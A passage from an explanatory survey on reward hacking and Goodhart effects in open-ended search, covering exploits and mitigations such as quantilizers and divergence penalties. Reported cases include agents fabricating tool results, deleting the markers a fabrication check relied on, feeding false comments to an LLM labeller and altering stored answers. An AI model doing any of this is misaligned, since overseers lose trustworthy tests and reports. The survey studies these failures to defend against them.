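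Endless minor variations are a harder test. Imagine a machine that makes vases, each slightly taller than the last, with random errors of variance σ² in their height. The observer fits a straight line to the heights so far and extends it. The expected squared error for vase T is then

σ² · [1 + 1/t + 12(T − (t + 1)/2)² / (t(t² − 1))]

Once the observer has seen two vases, this error grows with T and shrinks with t, so both conditions hold. With σ = 1 mm, the expected squared error after 100 vases is 1.04 mm² for the next vase and 11.8 mm² for vase 1,000. After 999 vases, the error for vase 1,000 has fallen to 1.004 mm², of which 1 mm² is random variation. The machine is open-ended by the definition, although the observer soon has almost nothing left to learn about the next vase. Requiring a minimum rise in surprise would not exclude the machine, because the error grows without limit as T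 increases.

The formula doesn't contain the rate at which the vases grow, so it would be the same if the machine made the same vase every time with random errors. Whether such noise counts as novel therefore depends on how the observer predicts. An observer who assumes a constant distribution finds no novelty in it, but one who always allows for a trend finds some.

The observer's error measure, ℓ, matters just as much. If it recorded only whether a vase holds water, the machine would stop counting as open-ended once the observer could predict that perfectly. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and say that the choice of ℓ expresses what the observer finds interesting. They require the observer to fix ℓ without knowledge of the system, since otherwise the observer could ignore the artifacts and invent better ones. But this brings back the problem of specifying in advance what matters.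 *TerraLingua* (2026) similarly objects that most definitions in the field fix what to study and which dimensions to compare, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody fully anticipated.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's ability and memory. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is open-ended for an expert who can learn from its moves but not for an oracle that already knows perfect play. It also stops being open-ended for an average player, who eventually can't learn from it. Someone reading Wikipedia in a sensible order would find it open-ended only until they began to forget the earlier articles. Hughes and colleagues argue that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed, and that human observers should come first where safety is concerned. But they note that a system can meet the definition without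 having explored its space well. Researchers have found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

### From tests to search targets

Some recent work uses such measures to guide a search as well as to judge a finished system. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) combines measures of complexity and evolutionary activity to guide a search for simulated worlds in which patterns of matter evolve. The search aims to cover many combinations of values rather than to maximise one.

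The details of a measure matter more once it steers a search. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) compares two versions of an activity measure for simulated worlds. The first adds up the mass of each component at every step, so a world where nothing changes keeps gaining activity. The second discounts periods of stasis and adds activity when a component's share of the population rises. This stops a static world from gaining activity, but two components that alternate in dominance might still gain it forever.

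*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues for studying the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of just trying to quantify it. It points out that some measures in MODES, a toolbox for analysing evolving systems, make sense only in Avida, a program for evolving digital organisms. Hughes and colleagues disagree and consider measurement possible and important. They suggest asking people to rate novelty and learnability, using language models as judges, or training a separate model to predict the artifacts.

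## What happens when the search can influence its evaluator?

People, language models and trained predictors all judge an outcome from evidence such as a video, a log file or a written description, so an outcome that alters the evidence can score high without being good. One example is the model that learned to get a "Yes" by using stock phrases, which changed the verdict without improving the mathematics. The hip-gliding humanoid is a different kind of failure, because the simulator counted its foot contacts correctly.

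### Causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, an action changes the score and breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms by what the action changes. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "affects".

- *Shared cause* (goal ← X → score). Somebody changes X. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in taking tests, where results on two tests used to go together. Suppose each result is the pupil's test-taking skill plus an independent part that varies just as much. The correlation between the tests is then 0.5. If training brings every pupil to the same skill, the correlation drops to zero. Both results may have improved, but one no longer helps to predict the other.
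- *Intermediary* (goal → X → score). Somebody sets X directly, as when a child who wants to stay at home holds the thermometer to a lamp. The reading follows the temperature of the thermometer, which no longer depends on the child's.
- *Metric manipulation* (goal → score, with the score set from outside). A teacher who simply changes the grades does this.

These failures can occur even when the earlier relationship between score and goal was understood correctly. For example, a model of wind speeds may be accurate until somebody uses it to build so many windmills that they slow the wind. Past data therefore offer little protection, since they were collected when nobody was acting on the score.

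### Adversarial Goodhart

An agent with its own aims can cause any of these changes on purpose. In the simplest case, the diagram is goal → score ← Y. The designer overlooked Y, and an agent who profits from the score controls it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras. The number of dead cobras depended on hunting, which the authorities wanted, and on breeding, which they had not considered.

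The agent doesn't need a reward from the designer. Suppose a buyer chooses products by quality plus packaging, and a supplier decides which products to offer. Profit margins are high or low, packaging is attractive or plain, and all four combinations are equally common. The supplier offers only attractively packaged products with high margins and plainly packaged ones with low margins. The range as a whole still has average margins, so it looks harmless, but the buyer prefers attractive packaging and therefore tends to choose high-margin products. Manheim and Garrabrant give a general version of this example and connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that people corrupt an indicator more when more decisions depend on it.

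### Why a search needs no intentions

The cobra breeders and the supplier understand how the other side decides. A search can get similar results without any understanding, because it only has to try many variations and keep those that score well. If one variation in a thousand happens to alter the evidence in its own favour, selection keeps it for the same reason it would keep a real improvement. After many rounds, the surviving variations exploit the evaluator's weaknesses as if someone had designed them to do so.

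Dharna and colleagues retell a case from 2001 in which Wilke's team was working with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. To block all mutations that made the organisms copy faster, the team tested every mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever the particular inputs of the test environment appeared. The filter had made this behavior an advantage, since a mutant that was slow only during the test would pass it and then leave more offspring than its rivals outside.

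Unlike an opponent who plans ahead, a search that always keeps the best scorer can't accept a loss now for a gain later, so it will miss exploits that require several useless steps first. This limits open-ended searches less, because their archives often keep outcomes with poor scores, and any of these can be the starting point of a later exploit.

### A fixed rule, a rival and a human judge

The simplest evaluator to influence is a fixed rule. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers test whether an agent can fight, navigate and survive by having it find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) gave this task to an agent trained with Motif, a method that rewards an agent for what a language model rates as progress in the game. According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif agent succeeded in 40% of runs, where earlier methods had often failed.

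The team found from the runs that the agent had never left the first level. It had killed and eaten a creature that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change shape at random each turn. Once a monster next to the agent took the shape of the Oracle, the rule counted the task as solved, because it judged the agent's surroundings by what the screen showed. Random shapes can satisfy such a rule if they change often enough. With one monster nearby and 400 equally likely shapes, for example, the Oracle would appear within 500 turns about 71% of the time.

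Agents in a 2021 NetHack competition had failed in a more ordinary way, by staying on the early levels and earning points legitimately for killing monsters. No earlier method that researchers tested on the Oracle task had found the hallucination loophole. Klissarov's team speculated that Motif found it because it explores more deeply and encounters rarer parts of the game. So a rule that holds up against weak searches may still fail against a stronger one, as in the earlier calculation with one exploit in 10,000 candidates. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix, but reading the monster's identity from the game's internal records would presumably have closed this loophole.

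PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the fixed rule with a comparison between two learning agents to create training environments that are difficult but not impossible. The ideal measure would be regret, the gap between the best possible score in an environment and the score of the agent in training, called the protagonist. Since the best possible score is rarely known, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score instead. A third program designs the environments and receives the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as its reward. The antagonist trains to widen this gap and the protagonist to narrow it. The designer gets no reward for an impossible environment, where both agents fail, or a trivial one, where both succeed.

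The method failed on a robot-control task in which the designing program could change the resistance of the robot's joints during a run. The program appeared to apply stronger forces to the protagonist than to the antagonist. Suppose both agents would score 60 under the same forces, so the fair gap is zero. If the program lets the antagonist reach 90 and holds the protagonist to 20, the measured gap is 70. That gap makes the environment look ideal for training, but the protagonist's low score results from unequal treatment and is little evidence of what it still has to learn.

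The difference in forces is Y in the diagram for adversarial Goodhart. The team never fully established how the designer told the agents apart. The agents may have come to move through different positions, so that the designer could tell from the robot's current position which agent was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the designer could recognise. Dharna and colleagues report no fix for this case either. Choosing one set of forces for both agents before either starts would probably prevent this failure, but then the forces could not respond to the robot's movements.

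Human judges can fail in much the same way. In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. The system inferred a reward from their choices. The controller learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. It had started with random movements and had no built-in aim of deceiving anyone. The judges presumably favored clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and covering an object is much easier than gripping it. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. Closer attention might not have been enough, since the judges could see little in the original view that distinguished a grasp from a hand in front of the object.

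In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort exploits into four levels. The lowest involves surface features such as answer length, and the highest involves the tools, tests and cameras people use to observe a system. They expect exploits to move up these levels as systems become more capable. The robot hand doesn't fit this pattern, because a weak system from 2017 produced an exploit at the highest level. What a search exploits seems to depend at least as much on what it can change as on how capable it is.

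### A judge that reads the candidate's own description

When the evaluator is a language model, a candidate can include text about itself. ACES (2024), a system by Pourcel and colleagues, collects programming puzzles that require different combinations of ten skills. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations has its own cell in a MAP-Elites-style archive. One language model, the generator, writes a puzzle and its solution for a chosen combination. After an automatic test confirms that the solution works, a second model, the labeller, reads the code and judges which skills it actually requires, which determines the puzzle's cell.

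Dharna and colleagues describe an archive that started with only three puzzles. The generator began to put comments falsely listing the demanding skills a puzzle tested above simple, unrelated code. The labeller repeated these lists, and the puzzles went into cells where they didn't belong. Most of the cells filled up, which made the collection look very diverse.

This exploit falsified the features used to sort the archive, whereas Batra's humanoid had made the foot contacts its cell required. An empty cell accepts the first entry it receives, so a false label was enough to fill it. The correctness test didn't prevent this, because a simple script can be correct even if its label is false. The skills were supposed to shape the code, and the code to determine the label, but the comment gave the generator a second way to affect the label. Pourcel's team removed that route by showing the labeller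 only the solution code.

Why the false comments spread is less clear. If the generator is given stored puzzles as examples, as is common in such systems, it can learn from a puzzle with a false comment to fill the next cell the same way. The archive began with three puzzles, so it would have contained few examples without false comments to counter this.

Rainbow Teaming (2024) searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Its prompts fooled the scoring model as well as the target model, and the team switched to a judge that compares candidates instead of scoring them.

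### Searches that rewrite programs and agents

The generator in ACES could change only the text it submitted, but a search that produces working programs can sometimes reach the evaluator's data. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, evolves programs for mathematical problems. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that an evolved program had altered the stored answer that the evaluator used to check the program's output.

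Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went further and let coding agents rewrite themselves. A coding agent here is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The search starts with one agent in its archive and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few children.
2. Let the parent study the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and build it into its own code.
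3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The underlying language model stays the same throughout. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from exploiting that benchmark, because the best agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks on a second benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

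An exploit appeared in a separate run with a different criterion. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test, and made up the results, without using any tool. Zhang and colleagues searched for agents that prevented this. Their agents recorded special markers whenever they used a tool, and a hidden check looked for imitations of these markers in the model's own text. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each, one if the check found no fabrications and one for using tools throughout.

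In 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 points by partly solving the problem of made-up tool use. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the markers that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Selecting only by score would have favored this exploit over the best honest attempt.

Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. Hiding that code was not enough to prevent them, because the markers were still in the agent's own code. It is hard to tell whether the modification was meant to defeat the check. A comment in the changed code describes a switch to a "structured format", so the change may have been routine tidying that happened to disable the check. Intent makes no difference to the search, because the change earns the same score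 either way.

These agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives a search more to influence, but it isn't evidence that either system has produced exploits.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) counts exploits in a search for algorithms. The system it studies, Vesper, uses coding agents to improve a program that places 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1. The circles must not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634. Since the circles' total area can't exceed 1, no valid score can exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. When the stronger of two OpenAI models wrote the programs and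 nothing checked for exploits, the highest recorded score was over ten billion.

In other runs, a second agent reviewed each program and rejected those that exploited the scoring. It rejected 7.8% of the programs by the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also look up earlier attempts. It rejected none by the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

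Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. That agrees with the NetHack case, but they compared only two models, with two runs per set-up. The reviewing agent also ran on the weaker model, so it might have missed that model's exploits. That is less likely because the weaker model's highest score in the runs without a reviewer was a plausible 2.636.

### How one exploit spreads through an archive

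An exploit does more damage when the search uses it as a parent than when it remains a single entry, because its offspring often inherit whatever made it score high. How fast it spreads depends largely on how the search chooses parents.

Vesper keeps five populations of at most five programs each. It takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of a population by score and 30% from the rest. In a population of five, the top fifth is a single program, so an exploit with an impossible score immediately becomes the parent of 70% of new programs there. Once its variants fill all five places, the other 30% of parents are exploits too. After every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the best programs of each population to neighbouring populations in a ring. An exploit that stays on top would reach all five populations after at most four rounds of copying, or 200 programs.

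Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit could make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless", but their own results don't show so large an effect. They write that rejecting exploits improved the stronger model's results. Yet in one set-up, their figures show the same best valid score, 2.63599, with and without the reviewer, and in the other, the runs with the reviewer did worse, at 2.63110 against 2.63599. The exploits may have appeared only after the search had found its best arrangement, and with two runs per set-up, the differences could also be chance.

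The Darwin Gödel Machine lowers an agent's chance of becoming a parent as it has more children. This limits each agent, but an exploit can still spread through its descendants. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent's weight in parent selection is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent whose exploit earns it a score of 2 starts with a weight of 2, which falls to 0.5 after three children. But if the children inherit the exploit, each has a weight of 2, and the family's total is 6.5. A family of the same shape with scores of 1 has a total of 3.25, so the exploiting family keeps its twofold advantage.

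If the agent with the exploit that Zhang and colleagues found became a parent, descendants that inherited its code without markers would pass the check for made-up tool use whatever they did. Selection could then no longer favour the ones that solved the problem, because they would score no better on that check than the rest.

MAP-Elites spreads its choice of parents much more evenly. If it picks at random among 1,000 occupied cells, an exploit in one cell supplies only one parent in 1,000. It can still take over, however. Suppose that half of an exploit's offspring are also exploits, that these land in random cells, and that they outscore any ordinary occupant. When k cells contain exploits, the chance that the next evaluation adds another is

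½ · (k/1,000) · (1 − k/1,000)

The first new exploit takes about 2,000 evaluations on average to appear, but each exploit can then become a parent of others, and exploits fill half the archive after about 15,000 evaluations, or 1.5% of a million-evaluation run. Real offspring tend to land closer to their parents than this estimate assumes, which slows the spread. Some exploits also work only in a few cells. The hip glide, for example, could not spread to cells that require both feet on the ground most of the time.

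The archive's rules also determine how much of the damage researchers can undo. MAP-Elites discards each solution it replaces, so deleting the exploits afterwards leaves empty cells that may once have held good solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that can still edit code and records its ancestry, so researchers who discover an exploit can trace the agents that inherited it and restart from an ancestor without it.

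## Does searching less hard help?

Strong selection finds more exploits and spreads them faster, so an obvious remedy is to keep the criterion but select less strictly by it. The best-known version is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor (not the Taylor who answered Hintze) proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, and a fraction q. It ranks the outcomes by the criterion and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it samples from the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

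The main result is a limit on harm, and the proof is short. The probability of outcome a is γ(a) under the base distribution and Q(a) under the quantilizer.

1. The outcomes in the top fraction have a total probability of q under γ.
2. Drawing only from them multiplies each one's probability by 1/q and reduces all others to zero. An outcome that straddles the cut-off gets less than the full factor. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a.
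3. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then the expected cost is Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a), which is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know c. If a draw from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, a draw from its top 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. A rule that gave some outcome more than 1/q times its base probability would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that outcome. In *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum discussion, one writer considers this optimality result more important than the general advice to stay close to a safe policy.

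### The rare exploit again

The earlier population with one exploit in 10,000, which scores 10 and is worth nothing, shows what the rule can do.

| Rule | Chance of an exploit | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Random draw from the top 0.1% | 10% | 3.1 |
| Random draw from the top 0.01% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
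| Best of 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Exploits make up 0.01% of all candidates and all fall in the top 1%, so a random draw from the top 1% has a 1% chance of being an exploit. Taking the best of 100 random candidates carries about the same risk, because a candidate can win only if it is drawn, and 100 draws make that at most 100 times as likely as a single draw does. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler rule that is almost as good.

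The two rules differ when the search gets bigger. With 100,000 candidates, the highest-scoring one is almost certainly an exploit, but a random choice among the top 1,000 is still an exploit only 1% of the time. At a fixed q, extra candidates do no harm but hardly help.

In the table, lowering q from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the average worth from its highest value to zero. So q has to stay well above the share of exploits, which a designer usually doesn't know.

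An archive could quantilize within each cell. If each of 1,000 cells receives 1,000 candidates and keeps one of its ten best at random, about 10 cells end up with an exploit, compared with 95 if each keeps its best. But this wouldn't have kept the hip-gliding humanoid out of its corner of the grid, because if nearly everything that lands in a cell is an exploit, so is nearly everything in the cell's top 1%.

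### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound's usefulness depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares sampling from a trusted distribution to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely safe. It then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

The guarantee also requires that whatever the criterion omits never improves true performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as U + I, where U is the criterion and I is everything it leaves out. The base distribution is human demonstrations, in which I averages at least −k. If I is never positive, the quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average U minus k/q.

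This can fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions bring an unmeasured gain of 100 and the other half an unmeasured loss of 100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the losing half scores higher on U, a draw from the top 50% always loses 100. Carey shows that when hidden gains and losses have no limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. When losses have a limit but gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximising, never from anything in between. This is awkward for open-ended exploration, because people run such searches partly in the hope of benefits they didn't think to measure.

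Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep going and cover distance. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks, but somewhat worse than plain imitation on two. The clear success was the hopping robot, where imitating the top 1% of 3,835 recordings did substantially better than imitating all of them. The guarantee covers only the third task, a pinball game, and quantilizing didn't do best there. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates the results if imitation counts as one.

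Drawing from the top 1% of a generator's output is easy, since one can generate many candidates and sort them. Building a system that behaves like a quantilizer is harder when q is too small for this method. A comment on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and the forum's reference entry *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

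### Twenty rounds of mild selection

Evolutionary searches select in every generation, and the factors multiply. The calculation below doesn't come from a published source, though a close precedent exists.

Take a population in which the better half survives each generation and every survivor leaves two mutated offspring. Compare it with a population that undergoes the same mutations without selection, so that every candidate leaves one offspring. At best, selection keeps every candidate of some given kind and discards only others. That kind then leaves twice as many offspring as it would have without selection. The same holds in the next generation, so if μₜ(a) and νₜ(a) are the expected shares of candidate a after t generations with and without selection,

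μₜ(a) ≤ 2ᵗ · νₜ(a)

If half survive each generation, the expected harm after t generations is at most 2ᵗ times what it would be without selection, which is 1,048,576 times after 20 generations. If a fraction q survives each generation, the bound is (1/q)ᵗ.

An exploit's share of the population can grow as fast as this bound allows. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit at the start, all its offspring are exploits, and mutation never creates new ones. The expected share would stay at one in 10,000 without selection, but selection doubles it each generation, so exploits fill the population by generation 14. In other cases the bound is very loose. An exploit that needs twenty particular mutations may be so rare without selection that even a million times as many would still be very few.

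The calculation assumes that each offspring has one parent and that mutation does not depend on the score. The bound is much looser when two parents are crossed, because both come from the selected half. In a large population that pairs survivors at random, the factor is 4 after one generation, 64 after two, and about a billion after four. MAP-Elites has no fixed factor, since a design can have any number of offspring while it occupies its cell.

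A search with single parents would have to keep 79% of its candidates each generation to stay within a factor of 100 over 20 generations, which is very weak selection. A run of thousands of generations would have to keep an even larger share.

The precedent is *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a forum post about a scheme in which quantilizers choose question-answering systems that then supply the criterion and the base distribution for the next round. If a catastrophe has probability c under the base distribution, one round raises it to at most c/q. Further rounds weaken the bound "until we have no bound at all". The post considers whether each round might get so much better at recognising catastrophes that the risks add up to very little. If the risk halved every round, the total would stay below twice the first round's. But the post finds no clear argument that the improvement would be large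 enough, and in an ordinary evolutionary search the criterion doesn't improve at all.

According to MIRI, Jessica Taylor had already found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a system makes 20 choices between two equally likely options and always takes the better one. It is then certain to produce a sequence that originally had about a one-in-a-million chance. If it drew from the top half of complete sequences instead, no sequence would become more than twice as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a method for choosing a whole policy in this way and shows that the computation is feasible. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty at each step, so it doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

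Another problem with repeatedly selecting a top percentage is that it favours erratic designs when scores are noisy. The cross-entropy method, an established optimisation technique, samples solutions, keeps the best few per cent and concentrates the next samples around them. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that with noisy scores this doesn't maximise the average. If the cut-off is 2, a design that always scores 1 is never kept, while a design that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2 is kept about 16% of the time. The search would move towards erratic designs even without any exploits.

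### Good enough

Satisficing means accepting any outcome above a fixed threshold. As Arbital's cauldron story showed, such a rule may still accept a flood or a second machine that maximises. MIRI presents quantilization, which imitates a random draw from the top of a base distribution, as a formal version of satisficing that can partly avoid this problem. Handing the job to a maximiser is a good way to pass a threshold, but it isn't necessarily a good way to imitate such a draw, because that plan would be rare in the base distribution.

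The two rules are equivalent if candidates arrive at random from the base distribution and the search takes the first that passes. In that case, q is the share of candidates that pass. In the rare-exploit population, a threshold of 2.33 is the same as drawing from the top 1%. Scores go up to 10, but even at a threshold of 4, three-quarters of the candidates that pass are exploits, and the average worth is only about 1.0. If something other than chance determines which candidates arrive first, the bound no longer holds.

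The evolutionary counterpart is the *minimal criterion*, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010. Anything that meets the criterion may reproduce, and nothing gains by exceeding it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) links this yes-or-no threshold to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Brant and Stanley extended the criterion in 2017 to two populations that evolve together, mazes and the neural networks that try to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it.

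A fixed threshold has an advantage over keeping the better half, because the factor by which each generation loosens the bound can shrink as more candidates pass. Suppose half of a large population passes in the first generation and 95% in each of the next 19, since the offspring of successful candidates mostly succeed too. The bound then loosens by a factor of 2 · (1/0.95)¹⁹, or about 5.3. Keeping the better half for 20 generations loosens it by a factor of about a million, because the standard rises with the population and half the candidates fail every time.

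But a minimal criterion doesn't remove an exploit that passes it. It only prevents the exploit from gaining any further advantage over legitimate candidates. The mazes also show how easy the criterion can be to meet, since a very easy maze and a network that solves it meet each other's criterion indefinitely. Stanley argues, as reported in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), that minimal criteria promote diversity by avoiding aggressive optimisation. He also recommends limited resources and environments that evolve along with their inhabitants. His argument is about diversity and gives little direct evidence about exploits.

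*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies the idea to language models and tasks that evolve together. One filter removes models that produce gibberish, which, according to the paper, might otherwise take over by matching correct answers with random characters. Another removes tasks that no model in the population can solve, which is meant to stop tasks from getting ever harder without any model learning from them. Batra's height rule for the humanoid worked in much the same way. Candidates can also evolve to cheat a pass-or-fail test, as Wilke's digital organisms did.

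### When to stop

If worth first rises and then falls as a search continues, the designer could stop before the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule with a guarantee. They worked with small artificial decision problems, such as grid worlds, where they knew the true reward. They made proxies at varying distances from that reward by blending it with a second, random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, stronger optimisation of the proxy eventually reduced the true reward.

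Their explanation is geometric. An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Each possible behaviour is a point, and the points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the expected reward rises in proportion to how far the agent moves in that direction. Training first moves the agent straight in the proxy's direction. When the agent reaches a face, it can't continue that way, so it moves along the face at an angle to the proxy's direction, and the angle grows as it meets more faces.

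The rule follows from adding two angles. Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, and the next step is at an angle α to the proxy's direction. The step is then at most α + θ from the true reward's direction, so it can't reduce the true reward unless α + θ exceeds 90°. Training should stop at that point, which is when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half the unobstructed rate.

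Early stopping prevented the fall in all the experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average. Some loss was inevitable because the rule has to allow for the worst reward function within θ, and about four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent.

Someone also has to set θ, a limit on how far the criterion differs from a goal that may not be written down anywhere. Estimating it from ordinary samples would be risky. In the rare-exploit population, the correlation of 0.995 would suggest an angle of about 6°, and a search with that setting would continue until its progress had fallen to a tenth of the original rate. In an archive, some cells receive thousands of candidates before others receive any, so no single stopping time suits them all.

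### Which distance to penalise

Another approach lets the search continue but penalizes it for moving away from the base distribution. Language model developers usually penalize KL divergence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for using the chi-squared divergence, χ², instead. It takes the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the base distribution. For a draw from the top 1%, χ² is 99.

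They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r > 0, under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them P for the proxy and T for the truth. Their guarantee then amounts to

average T ≥ (average P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

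P equals rT plus an error that is uncorrelated with T and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A shift of size χ² can change the average of any quantity, including this error, by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

In the rare-exploit population, this guarantees an average worth of about 1.7 for a draw from the top 1%, and the actual average is 2.6. For a search that returns only exploits, it guarantees 0, which is exactly right because the enormous score and penalty cancel.

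KL divergence works much worse here. A search that maximises its average score minus its KL divergence does best by multiplying each candidate's probability by a factor proportional to e raised to the candidate's score. Exploits then make up 57% of the results, and the average worth is 0.4. The KL divergence is 4.8 nats, hardly more than the 4.6 nats of a draw from the top 1%, where exploits make up 1%. Their χ² divergences are far apart, at about 3,270 and 99. Because KL divergence uses a logarithm, a search can put a great deal of probability on something very rare without raising the divergence much. This is also why Kwa and colleagues could construct bad policies within any KL limit when rewards have heavy tails. A limit on χ² rules out those constructions as long as the scores have a finite variance.

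Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the distance should compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They train a separate network to estimate this distance. The usual penalty compares only the probabilities of actions, but a small change in actions can lead to very different states. For example, turning the steering wheel slightly too far once can take a car off the road. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model on human preferences, their method worked better than comparing actions alone. Using χ² instead of KL often gave higher true reward, but not always.

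Penalizing unusual actions may not be enough to limit hidden losses. In his forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey warns that an agent which subtracts a fixed penalty for each improbable action may still choose the same action every time, with no limit on that action's hidden loss. KL and χ² divergence apply to the whole distribution, so they grow as the agent concentrates on one choice.

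The guarantee depends on knowing r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A designer who estimated r from 1,000 random candidates in the rare-exploit population would probably see no exploit, so the estimate would be r = 1 and the penalty would disappear. The penalty also rules out discoveries that are new in the sense that the base policy never makes them, because χ² is infinite for anything that policy never does.

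### Limits on best-of-n

Recent work applies these ideas when a language model generates several answers and an evaluator picks one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect reward must eventually make the answers worse. It proposes Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of candidates, and HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting. In its experiments, hedging in this way clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n. Finding the right setting presumably takes some information about true quality, because the evaluator's scores keep rising after true quality peaks.

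Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the best response to a KL penalty when rewards are uniformly distributed, as they are when ranks replace scores. Using ranks makes the KL penalty far safer than in the example above, because an exploit with a score of 10 ranks only just above the best honest candidate. A penalty that lets no probability rise more than a hundredfold then keeps exploits to about 1%.

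*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar pattern for ordinary best-of-n on a set of school mathematics problems: performance rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. It criticises an earlier safeguard by Huang and colleagues as too conservative, because the safeguard rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. The paper proposes still selecting from many candidates but lowering the evaluator's score for unfamiliar ones.

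*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimisation in general would probably reduce performance significantly, because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones, and that the benefit would probably not justify the loss. The paper describes limiting how far ahead a system plans as more promising. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that combining this limit with approval of individual steps prevented exploits that take several steps to set up. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that short-sighted agents suffered less from Goodhart effects.

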